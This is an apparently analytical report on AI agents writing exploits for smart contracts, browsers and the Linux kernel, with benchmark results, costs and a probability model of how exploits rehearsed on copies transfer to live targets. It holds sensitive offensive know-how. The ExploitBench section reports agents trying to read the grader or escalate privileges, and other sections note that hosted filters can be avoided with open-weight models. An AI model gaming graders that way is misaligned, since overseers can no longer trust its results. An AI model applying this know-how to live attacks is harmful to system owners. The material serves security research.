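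*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) returns to real forks, with 541 past thefts, 200 of which are used to test exploitation. The agents were told which function had the flaw and what kind of flaw it was. An agent's score is the share of the original thief's profit that it takes, up to 100%. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7% and took $57.4 million in total, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The agents earned nothing for many steps, then often got a small test transaction to work and, within a few more steps, scaled it up to take as much as possible. They could safely start with a small test because there was nobody on the fork to notice it.

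### Contracts that nobody had attacked

An agent attacking a live contract with no known flaw has no answer to look up. On 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran two agents on forked copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts. Both agents found the same two previously unknown vulnerabilities and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in simulation. One pass over all the contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, against simulated revenue of about $1.30 per contract. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. Each try is very cheap, but an attacker who doesn't know where the flaws are has to pay for a great many tries.

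The two contracts show how soon an exact copy can stop matching its target. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. While the researchers were arranging a rescue, an anonymous, well-meaning hacker took the money first and returned it to its owners. The second contract lasted four days before a real attacker, who had found the flaw independently, drained about $1,000 from it.

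Gervais and Zhou estimated more generally how long such opportunities last. They replayed successful exploits on copies of the chain from earlier and earlier dates to find when each would first have worked. They could do this for 19 thefts, and in about half of them the flaw had been open for more than 24 days before the theft.

The paper's abstract gives the chance of success as 86–89% if A1 starts immediately and 6–21% if it starts a week late. Those two ranges seem to measure different things. The first is the chance of finishing before the real thief, while the second matches that chance multiplied by the model's chance of finding an exploit at all. On the second measure, o3-pro's chance falls from 46.5% to 21.0%. An attacker who starts a week late would therefore lose a little more than half of the opportunities, which is serious but much less than the abstract suggests.

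The attacker can keep the copy up to date without another intrusion, since anyone can fork the newest block and retest the exploit minutes before using it. A few blocks may still pass between the test and the attack, and someone else's trade in that time can move a price that the exploit depends on. If that happens, the blockchain can undo the transaction, and the attacker can adjust and resubmit it.

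### Rivals with the same copy

Other people can fork the chain too. In January 2026, somebody put a contract designed to exploit the Makina platform on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Rekt's *Makina*, an anonymous article that draws on the platform's own incident report, a searcher reverse-engineered the contract, reproduced the attack and carried it out one block later. Searchers are traders whose software scans the blockchain for profitable transactions and tries to make them before anyone else. The theft yielded 1,299 ether, worth about $4.1 million, and the person who had devised the attack got none of it.

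Protos' *Gmak! Flash loan hack hits DeFi platform Makina for $5M* also reports, citing the security firm PeckShield, that a bot appears to have got ahead of the original attacker. Two days later, Makina announced that it had recovered about 920 ether and had let the party that returned it keep a 10% reward (AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026)).

Any rehearsal would have told the attacker that the exploit worked, and it did work. The fork contained the flaw and the money but no searchers, whose software mostly runs on private machines. The earlier model therefore needs a third factor. If *r* is the chance that the attacker collects the money before anyone else does, the chance of success is

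*F* × *t* × *r*.

If attackers are almost certain to find an exploit that transfers, but four equally fast parties are after the same money, each has about a 25% chance of getting it. Attackers can raise *r*, the chance of beating rivals to the money, by submitting transactions through private channels, where rivals can't see them in advance. More tries on the fork or a more exact copy won't raise it. The Makina attacker revealed the method by publishing the contract before using it.

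SCONE-bench has no rivals either. It credits Mythos Preview with the money from the Makina flaw, which the first real attacker never received.

### Pauses and attacks in several steps

Many platforms let someone pause a contract in an emergency. Makina's security council paused the whole platform after the theft, and the loss stayed within one pool. A monitoring firm had detected an attempted attack one block before the theft, too late for people to act.

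Automatic circuit breakers, which limit or pause transactions above a set size, could be quicker than people ordering a pause. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reports calls for more of them. But if the circuit breaker is part of the contract, the fork includes it, and an attacker can practise staying below the limit. An attacker can't rehearse how quickly people will order a pause, because those people are not on the fork. Their response time matters little, though, if the whole attack fits into one transaction, since it is over before anyone sees it.

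Failure on the live chain matters more when an attack takes several transactions, such as gathering votes to change a platform's rules or waiting for a delayed price to update. The blockchain undoes a failed transaction, but not the successful ones before it. By the third step, the attacker may have spent money and publicly revealed the plan, while the last step remains untried on the live chain. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark omits such attacks because it draws on a collection that reproduces each past theft as a single test. SCONE-bench uses the same collection, so both benchmarks concentrate on the attacks for which copying helps most.

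### AI in real thefts

Thieves have probably started using AI against smart contracts, but the evidence is indirect. Investigators told Bloomberg that they infer AI use from an attack's sophistication, its methods and how hard the target would have been to find. Some also saw the sudden rise in thefts as a clear sign, though it could have other causes. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that attackers took at least $36.7 million in six months from contracts with unpublished source code. The analysis firm Chainalysis connects this to language models, which can read compiled code far faster than people can. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) lists a $4.7 million theft by attackers using AI, but the summary is weak evidence because it is AI-generated.

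The totals for the first half of 2026 are consistent with many small thefts. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security platform Immunefi counted 207 incidents, more than in any earlier six months, and losses of about $972 million. DeFi exploit losses for the year so far were 74% below their 2022 peak. If agents have made it cheap to search for flaws, thefts from small, neglected contracts would probably increase first, but these totals don't show who or what found the flaws.

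Two thefts in April accounted for almost $600 million of the losses. An investigator at the forensics firm TRM Labs strongly suspects that North Korean hackers used AI to plan both. But forking a blockchain would have been little help with at least one of them. The thieves who took more than $280 million from the Drift exchange spent months posing as a trading firm and getting to know people who worked on the exchange. They then tricked employees into authorising malicious transactions.

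The benchmarks leave out thefts like this. Xiao and colleagues removed cases that relied on deceiving people or stealing private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments, and A1 excludes flaws that depend on such secrets. A fork shows exactly what a contract will do once it receives an authorised transaction, but it doesn't include the key or the employee who has to be persuaded to use it.

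## AI agents that develop exploits in isolated containers

Ordinary programs are almost as easy to copy as smart contracts. If a program's source code is public, anyone can build the same version that its users run and put it in a container, a sealed-off environment that its owner can delete and recreate in seconds. A forked blockchain is a more exact copy, because a smart contract does the same thing wherever it runs. Memory randomisation changes an ordinary program's layout in memory every time it starts, so the copy doesn't reveal where the live target's data is stored.

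In 2026, AI companies and university researchers gave agents many such copies and counted the exploits the agents wrote. The agents could crash a copy any number of times, so these tests give a good idea of what an attacker gains from unlimited retries. The results improved so fast that spring figures were out of date by autumn.

### Searching for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities in spring 2026. Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, then gave an agent running Mythos Preview a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. If the guess was wrong, it made another, sometimes after adding debugging code. It finished by reporting either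 that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with an input that triggered the flaw.

Many agents ran in parallel on different source files, starting with those a model had ranked most likely to contain something interesting. Another agent then read the reports and filtered out trivial problems.

The verifier was AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program so that it stops as soon as it misuses memory. Few false reports pass this test. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic had reported after testing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. But Carlini and colleagues chose memory errors partly because they are so easy to verify. AddressSanitizer would not detect a website showing one customer another customer's bills, because that flaw does not involve misusing memory.

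In one search, Anthropic ran the agents about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The agents found several dozen flaws, at a total cost of less than $20,000. The most serious flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

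An attacker therefore has to budget for the whole search. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw of this quality, a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and three thousand runs, which would cost about $60,000, would have a 95% chance.

### From a flaw to an exploit

Most flaws that crash a program don't obviously let anyone take it over. An exploit developer has to turn the flaw into a limited ability, such as reading memory that should be inaccessible, and build on that until the program runs the attacker's code. Until early 2026, AI models were much worse at this than at finding flaws.

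Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws the model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the newer model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor in 29 further attempts. Being able to retry without penalty had helped Opus 4.6 little, since it failed more than 99% of the time.

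These exploits worked on the engine by itself, but the real browser would still have confined them in a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a compromised part can do. Mythos Preview also wrote a web browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped from two sandboxes. But when it found a memory error in a program that runs virtual machines, which cloud companies rely on to isolate customers from one another, it couldn't turn the error into a working exploit.

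Sean Heelan had studied the same step a few months earlier in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. One of his agents had found a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and he asked agents running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios. The scenarios had different defences switched on and different goals, such as writing a file or connecting to an attacker's server. Together the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

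Most took less than an hour. In the hardest scenario, Heelan turned on many modern defences and removed every part of the interpreter that could use the file system. GPT-5.2 still wrote a file, in just over three hours and for about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he estimates the true cost was closer to $150.

Some of his scenarios also deliberately made the copy harder to exploit. The exploit had to work without information about what was already in memory, or without relying on fixed distances between items in memory, which tend to change from one build of a program to the next. Such an exploit depends on fewer facts about the copy, so it has a better chance of working on a slightly different target.

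QuickJS is a much easier target than a browser, though. Heelan estimates that it has a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. The agents also used only known gaps in the defences, as human exploit developers usually do, but they combined them in chains that Heelan had not seen before.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) was a larger test. It used 898 real vulnerabilities that had since been patched: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each one, an agent got the source code, the build files, the compiled program and its settings, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent then had two hours to write an exploit.

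The target ran separately from the agent's own copy and held a secret value that the agent could read only by running unauthorized code. The agent could attack repeatedly and ask for a reset whenever the target broke. Another model then read the record of each successful attempt to check that the agent had used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

In this arrangement the copy matches the target, because the agent has the program that the target runs and knows how it was started. Failed attempts on the target also carry no penalty, so *d*, the chance in the earlier model that an attempt ends the operation, is zero. ExploitGym therefore measures how well an agent searches when it can keep retrying until time runs out, not how often it would succeed against a server run by someone else.

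With the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. The researchers then reran the solved tasks with defences such as memory randomisation switched on.

| Kind of target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 (185) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
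| Linux kernel (193) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All (898) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Defences that have been standard for years therefore stopped most, but not all, of the exploits. Part of the drop may be due to chance, because each agent got only one attempt per task. An agent that solved a task once might have failed on a second attempt even with the defences still off. The researchers published no repeat attempts with the defences off for comparison.

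The success counts also leave out the many tasks in which the agents obtained the secret value through a flaw other than the assigned one. Including these, Mythos Preview obtained it in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched for another. These results don't measure how dangerous the assigned flaw is, but they are relevant to real attacks because an attacker can use any flaw that gives access to the machine.

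Extra time helped some models far more than others. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after two hours. The newer Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks in two hours, fewer than Opus 4.6, because it often decided early that a flaw couldn't be exploited and stopped. Being able to reset the copy doesn't help an agent that stops early or keeps failing in the same way.

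One solved task shows that a copy can mislead an attacker even when it is built from the right source code. GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed V8, but only in the debug build, which has extra internal checks for developers. On the release build, which users run, the same input produced a harmless error message. The agent had to infer the underlying bug from the failed check and find another way to trigger it on the release build. It succeeded, but its exploit no longer worked when the researchers switched the defences back on.

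AddressSanitizer creates a similar mismatch. It stops the program at the first memory error, which is ideal for finding flaws but makes exploiting them impossible, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all 520 ordinary programs without it. An attacker also needs at least two copies, one that reveals memory errors and one that keeps running after them, as the live target would.

### Memory randomisation and what restarts can settle

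An attacker often doesn't need to know the live target's memory layout in advance. Many exploits begin by making the target reveal one of its memory addresses, then calculate the others from it. If this step is reliable, the exploit works with any layout.

Other exploits depend on guessing part of a memory address. If that part has 16 equally likely values, each guess has a 6% chance of being right. This hardly matters on a copy, where the agent can keep trying and will succeed after 16 tries on average, but each wrong guess on a live target may crash a program that somebody is using. Wang and colleagues report that some of the exploits that got past memory randomisation in ExploitGym relied on repeated guessing of this kind, so the counts of 45 and 21 probably include exploits that would usually fail on a first attempt against a real system.

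The chance of transfer, *t*, combines two things that an attacker should keep apart. Let *w* be the share of fresh starts on which an exploit works, and *c* the chance that the copy matches the live target in everything else the exploit relies on, such as the version and the settings. If the exploit always fails when they don't match, then

*t* = *c* × *w*.

More offline work can raise *w*. Suppose *c* is 70% and an early exploit works on 60% of fresh starts, so *t* is 42%. If the attacker improves the exploit until it works on 95%, *t* rises to 67%. Further work on the same copy can add only a few points, because *t* can't exceed *c*.

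The attacker can also measure *w* as precisely as they like. If an exploit works on 300 fresh starts in a row, the attacker can be fairly sure that it is at least 99% reliable, since a less reliable exploit would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Restarts provide no information about *c*, however many the attacker runs.

The contents of memory are harder to classify. Programs keep much of their working data in a region called the heap, and its arrangement depends on what the program has been doing. A copy that has just started therefore has a tidier heap than a server that has handled requests from thousands of people for a month. An attacker can send simulated traffic to the copy before each test, as Heelan's scenarios with an unknown starting state did in a simple way, but has to guess what the real traffic looks like. If the guess is good, the difficulty becomes part of *w* and the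 attacker can practise against it; otherwise the difficulty stays in *c*.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 patched flaws in V8, with all of the engine's normal defences on. Its verifier uses changing layouts. The agent gets the patch, which shows where the flaw was, along with the source code and tools for building and debugging the engine. It can change its own copy of the engine freely, but the grader runs each submission on an untouched copy.

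The grader checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. It runs each submission three times, with a different memory layout and different secret values each time, and gives credit for an ability only if it appears in all three runs. This caught many false successes. In 429 submissions, agents had written a particular address into the exploit after seeing it once or guessing it, and none of these submissions earned any credit.

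Agents also tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges on the machine in 19 cases, but the container's restrictions stopped them. An agent left alone with a verifier can pass without writing an exploit if it can read the answers. An attacker who relied on that result would discover that it didn't work only after using it on a live target.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice within 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. On a typical one of those 18, it succeeded in two of its three trials. In a second set-up, automatic messages urged the model to continue when it stopped early and warned it when its turns were running out. It succeeded on 16 flaws in that set-up, and Cheng and colleagues report 21 across the two set-ups combined. At the time, GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model to run code of its choice,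 on one flaw in the paper and on two in later results.

Trials with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 successes once failed trials are included. The version with automatic messages cost more and was slightly less successful. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives a total of $36,428 for 122 trials, which matches the paper's average for that version and works out to about $2,300 per exploited flaw.

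Passing three rounds shows that an exploit doesn't depend on one fixed layout, but it is weaker evidence that the exploit is reliable. An exploit that works half the time has a one in eight chance of passing all three rounds. An agent may submit as often as it likes and keeps any credit it earns, so submitting that exploit eight times would give it a 66% chance of passing at least once. Lee and Brumley say that their rule gives too little credit to exploits that work only sometimes. That is true for a single submission, but an agent can make up for it by resubmitting.

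One of the 41 flaws provides better evidence of reliability. The publicly known exploits for it depended on chance that their users couldn't control, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, had once discussed the plan it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. Cheng and colleagues note that buyers of exploits care a great deal about stability because an attacker may get only one attempt.

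A plan that is too complicated for a busy expert may be practical for an agent that can test each step hundreds of times. If that is a general pattern, agents will produce more reliable exploits as well as more of them, which would make the single live attempt more likely to succeed. But the evidence here is one exploit for one version of one program. Lee and Brumley explicitly do not address whether an exploit still works when the attacker is unsure of the target's version or when the target's heap differs from the one in the test. Brumley also told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), that the results might not apply to other kinds of target, such as web applications.

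### The Linux kernel

Kernel exploits are where reliability is hardest to achieve. Wang and colleagues give several reasons:

- All the programs on a machine share the kernel's heap, so other programs keep rearranging it while the exploit runs.
- Many kernel flaws appear only when two events happen in a particular order within a very short time, and the attacker can't fully control the timing.
- A different version or a changed setting can alter the kernel's behaviour so much that the exploit needs another approach.
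- A kernel that crashes leaves little information about what went wrong.

An attacker can practise against the noise and the timing by running the exploit many times on a busy copy, although a copy with two processors may not reproduce the timing of a server with sixty-four. Differences in version and settings belong to *c*, and the attacker has to discover them. A crash leaves little information, so the agent learns less from each failure and the search is slower. A failed attack on the kernel is also easier to notice than one on most programs, because a kernel crash stops the whole machine.

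These difficulties fit the low kernel scores in ExploitGym in May 2026, when no model except Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more than one of the 193 tasks. Heelan had ended his essay by asking the large AI companies to spend billions of tokens on hard targets such as the Linux kernel and publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero. Results were very different by November 2026, when OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported 948 exploits.

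The agents, running a model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Cyber, worked on the latest Linux kernel in mid-October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages. One group of agents picked out the 7% of the code that mattered most for security and that an ordinary user could reach. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. The last group wrote exploits for the most promising ones, on machines with the normal protections of a widely used Linux distribution switched on.

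The exploits give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The whole run cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 per exploited flaw, including the cost of finding the flaws. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 flaws with the same system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

These agents could pick the most promising of 1,724 flaws, which made their work easier than in ExploitGym, where each task assigned one flaw. OpenAI also tried the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google contest that uses a hardened kernel with less code exposed to attack. The system produced 21 exploits in 112 hours, for $32,936. The real contest had accepted 26 such exploits from all its participants in 2026. Hardening therefore greatly reduced the number of exploits but raised the cost of each only to about $1,570.

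The verifier needed fixing after an early run. The agents had reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had gained control through a different flaw from the assigned one. OpenAI then added an independent check. As in ExploitGym, the mistake mattered for reporting the flaws to Linux's maintainers, but all 200 exploits would have been equally useful to an intruder.

At least one exploit worked for each of the 948 flaws, but that figure doesn't measure how often each exploit works on a freshly started machine or on one with a different kernel. The exploits all require an account on the target, so they are useful only to someone who already has some access. That person has an advantage over an outsider because they can usually look up the exact kernel version before choosing an exploit. OpenAI's researchers warn that an ordinary account on an unpatched machine should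 now count as full control for a well-equipped attacker.

### Later models and harder targets

Newer models have also raised the scores on ExploitGym, but the published figures come from different set-ups.

| Published | Who ran the test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Wang and colleagues, with the model makers | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| May 2026 | Wang and colleagues, with the model makers | Mythos Preview | 17.5% |
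| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

The June figures are from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* and the November ones are from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high in OpenAI's test as in the original paper. GPT-5.6-Cyber appears to be worse than its predecessor, but The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that it had scored higher on the same benchmark. OpenAI must have changed the conditions between June and November, so only scores from the same post are comparable. The two November scores show an improvement of about half in roughly three months.

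GPT-6 Cyber also completed 95% of the tasks in a benchmark called RemoteExploitBench. OpenAI said that in the one task it failed, the model had an exploit but couldn't get it to work remotely.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better exploit development had brought almost no improvement in staying hidden, as one would expect if retrying without consequences helps much more with developing exploits than with avoiding detection.

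### Who can see the search

A commercial model runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can watch for exploit development and refuse to help, even if the attacker's container has no connection to the target. Wang and colleagues had special access with these safeguards switched off. When they switched OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. The attackers who bought firewalls had a similar problem with telemetry, but a firewall's owner can disconnect it and keep using it, which isn't possible with a hosted model.

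Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid this. They are weaker than the best commercial models but already good enough for some targets. Firefox's developers publish the source code of a security fix before users receive it in an update, so until then anyone can read what was wrong and practise on the current version. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The attacker's copy is likely to be accurate because most users run the same release. The attacker also knows how long the opportunity will last.

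GLM 5.3 did much worse when the target differed from its copy. In *php2shell*, the security company Hacktron describes an October 2026 test in which it gave five models a working exploit for two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. Each model had to adapt the exploit to an isolated installation of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, which ran behind a separate web server. Claude Mythos 5.1 did this in 3 hours and 28 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours and 10 minutes. GLM 5.3 ran code on its local copy but had not broken into the remote installation after more than 20 hours. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never completed the exploit's first step.

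This test was small, but it isolates the problem of transfer unusually well because nobody had to find a flaw or invent an exploit. Hacktron concludes that the flaws can be exploited reliably, but that the exploit must be adapted to each target. It suggests this is one reason why, days after the flaws became public, there had been a lot of scanning but little sign of mass break-ins. It also suggests that attackers hold back because most stolen data is hard to sell and crime can lead to prison, which would be true even if exploits transferred perfectly.

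Even the successful models needed hours to adapt an exploit that already worked, on an installation where failure had no consequences. Against a real website, any failed attempts would have reached the live target and might have been logged. An attacker could avoid that only by first building a copy with the same version of MediaWiki, the same web server in front of it and the same settings.

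## AI agents that build the copy themselves

In most tests of AI exploit development, people prepare the copy of the target. ExploitGym, for example, gave its agents the program, its source code and its settings. A real attacker has to find the right version, get it running and work out what settings the target uses. If a human expert has to do this for every target, cheap agents that write exploits save the attacker less than the benchmarks suggest.

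Building a copy suits agents in one way, because a failed installation harms nobody and they can delete it and start again. Checking the copy is harder, because an agent can see whether it runs but not whether it matches a machine the agent has never accessed.

### Rebuilding software from a public record

Most publicly known vulnerabilities have an entry in a catalogue called CVE, with a number, a short description and the affected versions. The entry rarely explains how to build the vulnerable software or exploit the flaw. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a group of AI agents that tries to do both.

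CVE-GENIE downloads the latest affected version of the source code and collects the security advisories and the patch. One agent studies the project and plans the installation, another carries it out, and a third reviews the log. Other agents then write and review an exploit, and write a verifier that releases a secret string only if the exploit has the expected effect.

Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-GENIE on 841 entries published between June 2024 and May 2025, retrying failed ones in up to three rounds. It reproduced 428 of them (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per entry. In an earlier project that the researchers cite, human specialists spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory vulnerabilities, or about ten hours each. In preliminary tests, CVE-GENIE's successful reproductions took 18 minutes on average. It used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed,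 so the same design would probably do better now.

Those preliminary tests covered 60 entries. The agents built a correct installation for 32, wrote valid exploits for 16 of these, and produced good verifiers for 15. They therefore failed on more entries when building the copy (28) than when writing the exploit (16). Building the copy was also the main reason results varied between runs. In one run, an agent broke the installation by changing a system variable, and a fresh start fixed it.

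CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the vulnerabilities in libraries, but only 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. A library often takes one command to install, while a web application may need a database, several other services and accurate instructions. Every attempt to build the forum software Discourse failed because its installation file only linked to a website that the agents couldn't open.

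When an agent couldn't install a project, it sometimes wrote a simplified imitation and used that instead. An exploit that works on an imitation doesn't show that the real project is vulnerable, because the agent may have written the flaw into the imitation. The reviewing agents could detect this substitution, but the installing agent often failed to correct it even after five rounds of feedback. In a test on 15 entries that CVE-GENIE normally reproduced, removing the reviewers cut the successes to eight and increased the number of false successes.

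Withholding information about a vulnerability makes the work harder but doesn't prevent it. Of the same 15 entries, CVE-GENIE succeeded with 11 when it had no advisories, ten when it had no patch, and nine when it had only the short description.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, report higher rates for a system called Cve2PoC. It reproduced 82.9% of 387 vulnerabilities in packages from npm, a large collection of JavaScript software, and 54.3% of 230 in a more varied set. When an exploit fails, Cve2PoC checks whether the plan or the code was wrong, so that it doesn't keep debugging code for a plan that can't work. To count as valid, an exploit must also fail on the patched version, which shows that it uses the intended flaw.

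These rates aren't directly comparable with CVE-GENIE's 51%. Cve2PoC receives the package name and the vulnerable version with each task, and npm packages are easy to install. CVE-GENIE's rate for libraries, 73%, is much closer to the higher figure.

Both systems copy a product as its maker published it, without having to match a particular organisation's installation. Their results are therefore evidence about *F*, the chance of finding an exploit that works on the replica, but not about *t*, the chance that the exploit also works on the real target.

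### A twin of one particular target

Andreucci and Castiglione (2026), in *Automation-Exploit*, describe agents that copy a particular target, in almost exactly the way that the reply to the irreversibility objection proposes:

1. The agents examine a single machine over the network and collect any program files, source code and settings they can get from it.
2. If they find a possible memory error and have the program file, they build a digital twin, a replica closely matched to that one target. It runs the same file with a matching version of the system's standard library, and the agents test whether it behaves as expected.
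3. They try the exploit on the twin. After a crash, the system records the state of the processor, gives this to the agents and starts a fresh twin.
4. Once the exploit works reliably on the twin, they use it once on the target.

The researchers tried this in eight scenarios, three of which involved memory errors. In two of those three, the twins crashed 14 times: nine times in three runs against a Linux program and five times in two runs against a Windows program. Each of these five runs included at least one crash, so an attacker who sent the same drafts straight to the target would have crashed it in every run. In the third scenario, the twin never crashed because an automatic analysis of the program had already found the numbers the exploit needed.

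A twin also makes failures easier to interpret. When a live target stops responding, the attacker can't tell whether the program crashed, a firewall cut the connection or security software blocked the exploit. On the twin, the agents get an exact record of the crash and can correct the exploit.

Building the twins took 29.5 minutes, or 2.9% of the total time. This share is low partly because five of the eight scenarios didn't need a twin. In the three that did, building it took about 8% of the time, or about ten minutes each. Across all eight scenarios, reconnaissance, including collecting files, took 77.2% of the time, and writing and testing exploits took 19.9%.

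Reconnaissance averaged 99 minutes per scenario, all of it on the live target. If the hourly chance of detection is 5%, as assumed earlier for intruders on a live network, the agents have a 92% chance of finishing this phase unnoticed. If it is 50%, that falls to 32%. The 50% rate may be more realistic, because Andreucci and Castiglione say that collecting files is very noisy and expect a well-defended network to detect it immediately.

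The agents need the target's program file before they can build a copy of the target, so the copy can't protect them while they are getting the file. Practice machines have an intended solution, so the file is there to find. A company that runs its own program on a server has no reason to leave the file where strangers can download it. If the company uses a commercial product, the attacker can buy it or download it elsewhere, but then has to guess the version and settings.

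The evidence is also thin. Six of the eight targets were public practice machines whose solutions may have been in the models' training data. On a machine themed on the television series *Mr. Robot*, the agents guessed a password partly from the model's knowledge of the series. Andreucci and Castiglione wrote the other two targets themselves, which rules out memorised solutions but gave them control over the difficulty. They repeated only a few scenarios, at most three times each, and no target had active defenders or modern security software. The twins and the targets came from the same laboratory, so they were probably more alike than a twin and a stranger's server would be.

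### What a copy has to match

Having the target's own program file settles one part of the match, but the program's behaviour also depends on its surroundings.

| What has to match | Why it matters to an exploit | How an outsider can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | An update can move or remove the code that the exploit relies on | Many services reveal it; otherwise by guessing |
| Libraries | An exploit may reuse code from a library, whose position differs between builds | From the operating system's version, or from stolen files |
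| Settings and other patches | They can switch off a feature or change how memory works | Often only from inside the target |
| Hardware | The program may need a particular processor or chip, and timing can differ | From the model number, if the device is on sale |
| Load | Traffic from other users rearranges memory | By watching the target, or by guessing |

Some gaps come from how the copy is made. Andreucci and Castiglione's Linux twins run in containers, which share the host computer's kernel, so the agents can't use the twins to rehearse an attack on the target's kernel.

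An exploit can fail if the attacker is missing a single detail about the target. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a vulnerability in the Windows service that lets people use a computer remotely. In September the Metasploit project, which publishes free tools for testing security, released an exploit for it. Rapid7 warned in *Initial Metasploit exploit module for BlueKeep CVE 2019 0708* (2019) that the user had to specify the target's details by hand and that a wrong choice would crash the machine. Parts of the exploit also relied on the layout of kernel memory, which varied.

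Attackers soon used an exploit based on this one to install software that mines cryptocurrency, but many of the targets crashed. According to SecurityWeek's *BlueKeep Attacks Crash Systems Due to Meltdown Patch*, researchers discovered the attacks because of the crashes. Sean Dillon, one of the exploit's developers, concluded that the likely cause was a patch for Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors. He had developed the exploit on a machine without that patch, so he hadn't seen the crashes.

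In *Fixing Remote Windows Kernel Payloads to Bypass Meltdown KVA Shadow* (zerosum0x0, 2019), Dillon describes the exploit as fairly reliable in the laboratory but disappointing in security tests on real networks. He added a correction the next day, after another researcher told him that a BlueKeep exploit could be written so that the Meltdown patch made no difference. The exploit had relied unnecessarily on a detail that the patch changed, and testing on the developer's copy did not reveal this. One test on a patched machine probably would have.

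An attacker who knows a detail matters can build copies with and without it. Ten yes-or-no details make 1,024 combinations, a manageable number of virtual machines if agents can install the software. But someone has to think of each detail first. For example, a patch for a processor flaw is easy to overlook when the exploit targets a remote desktop service.

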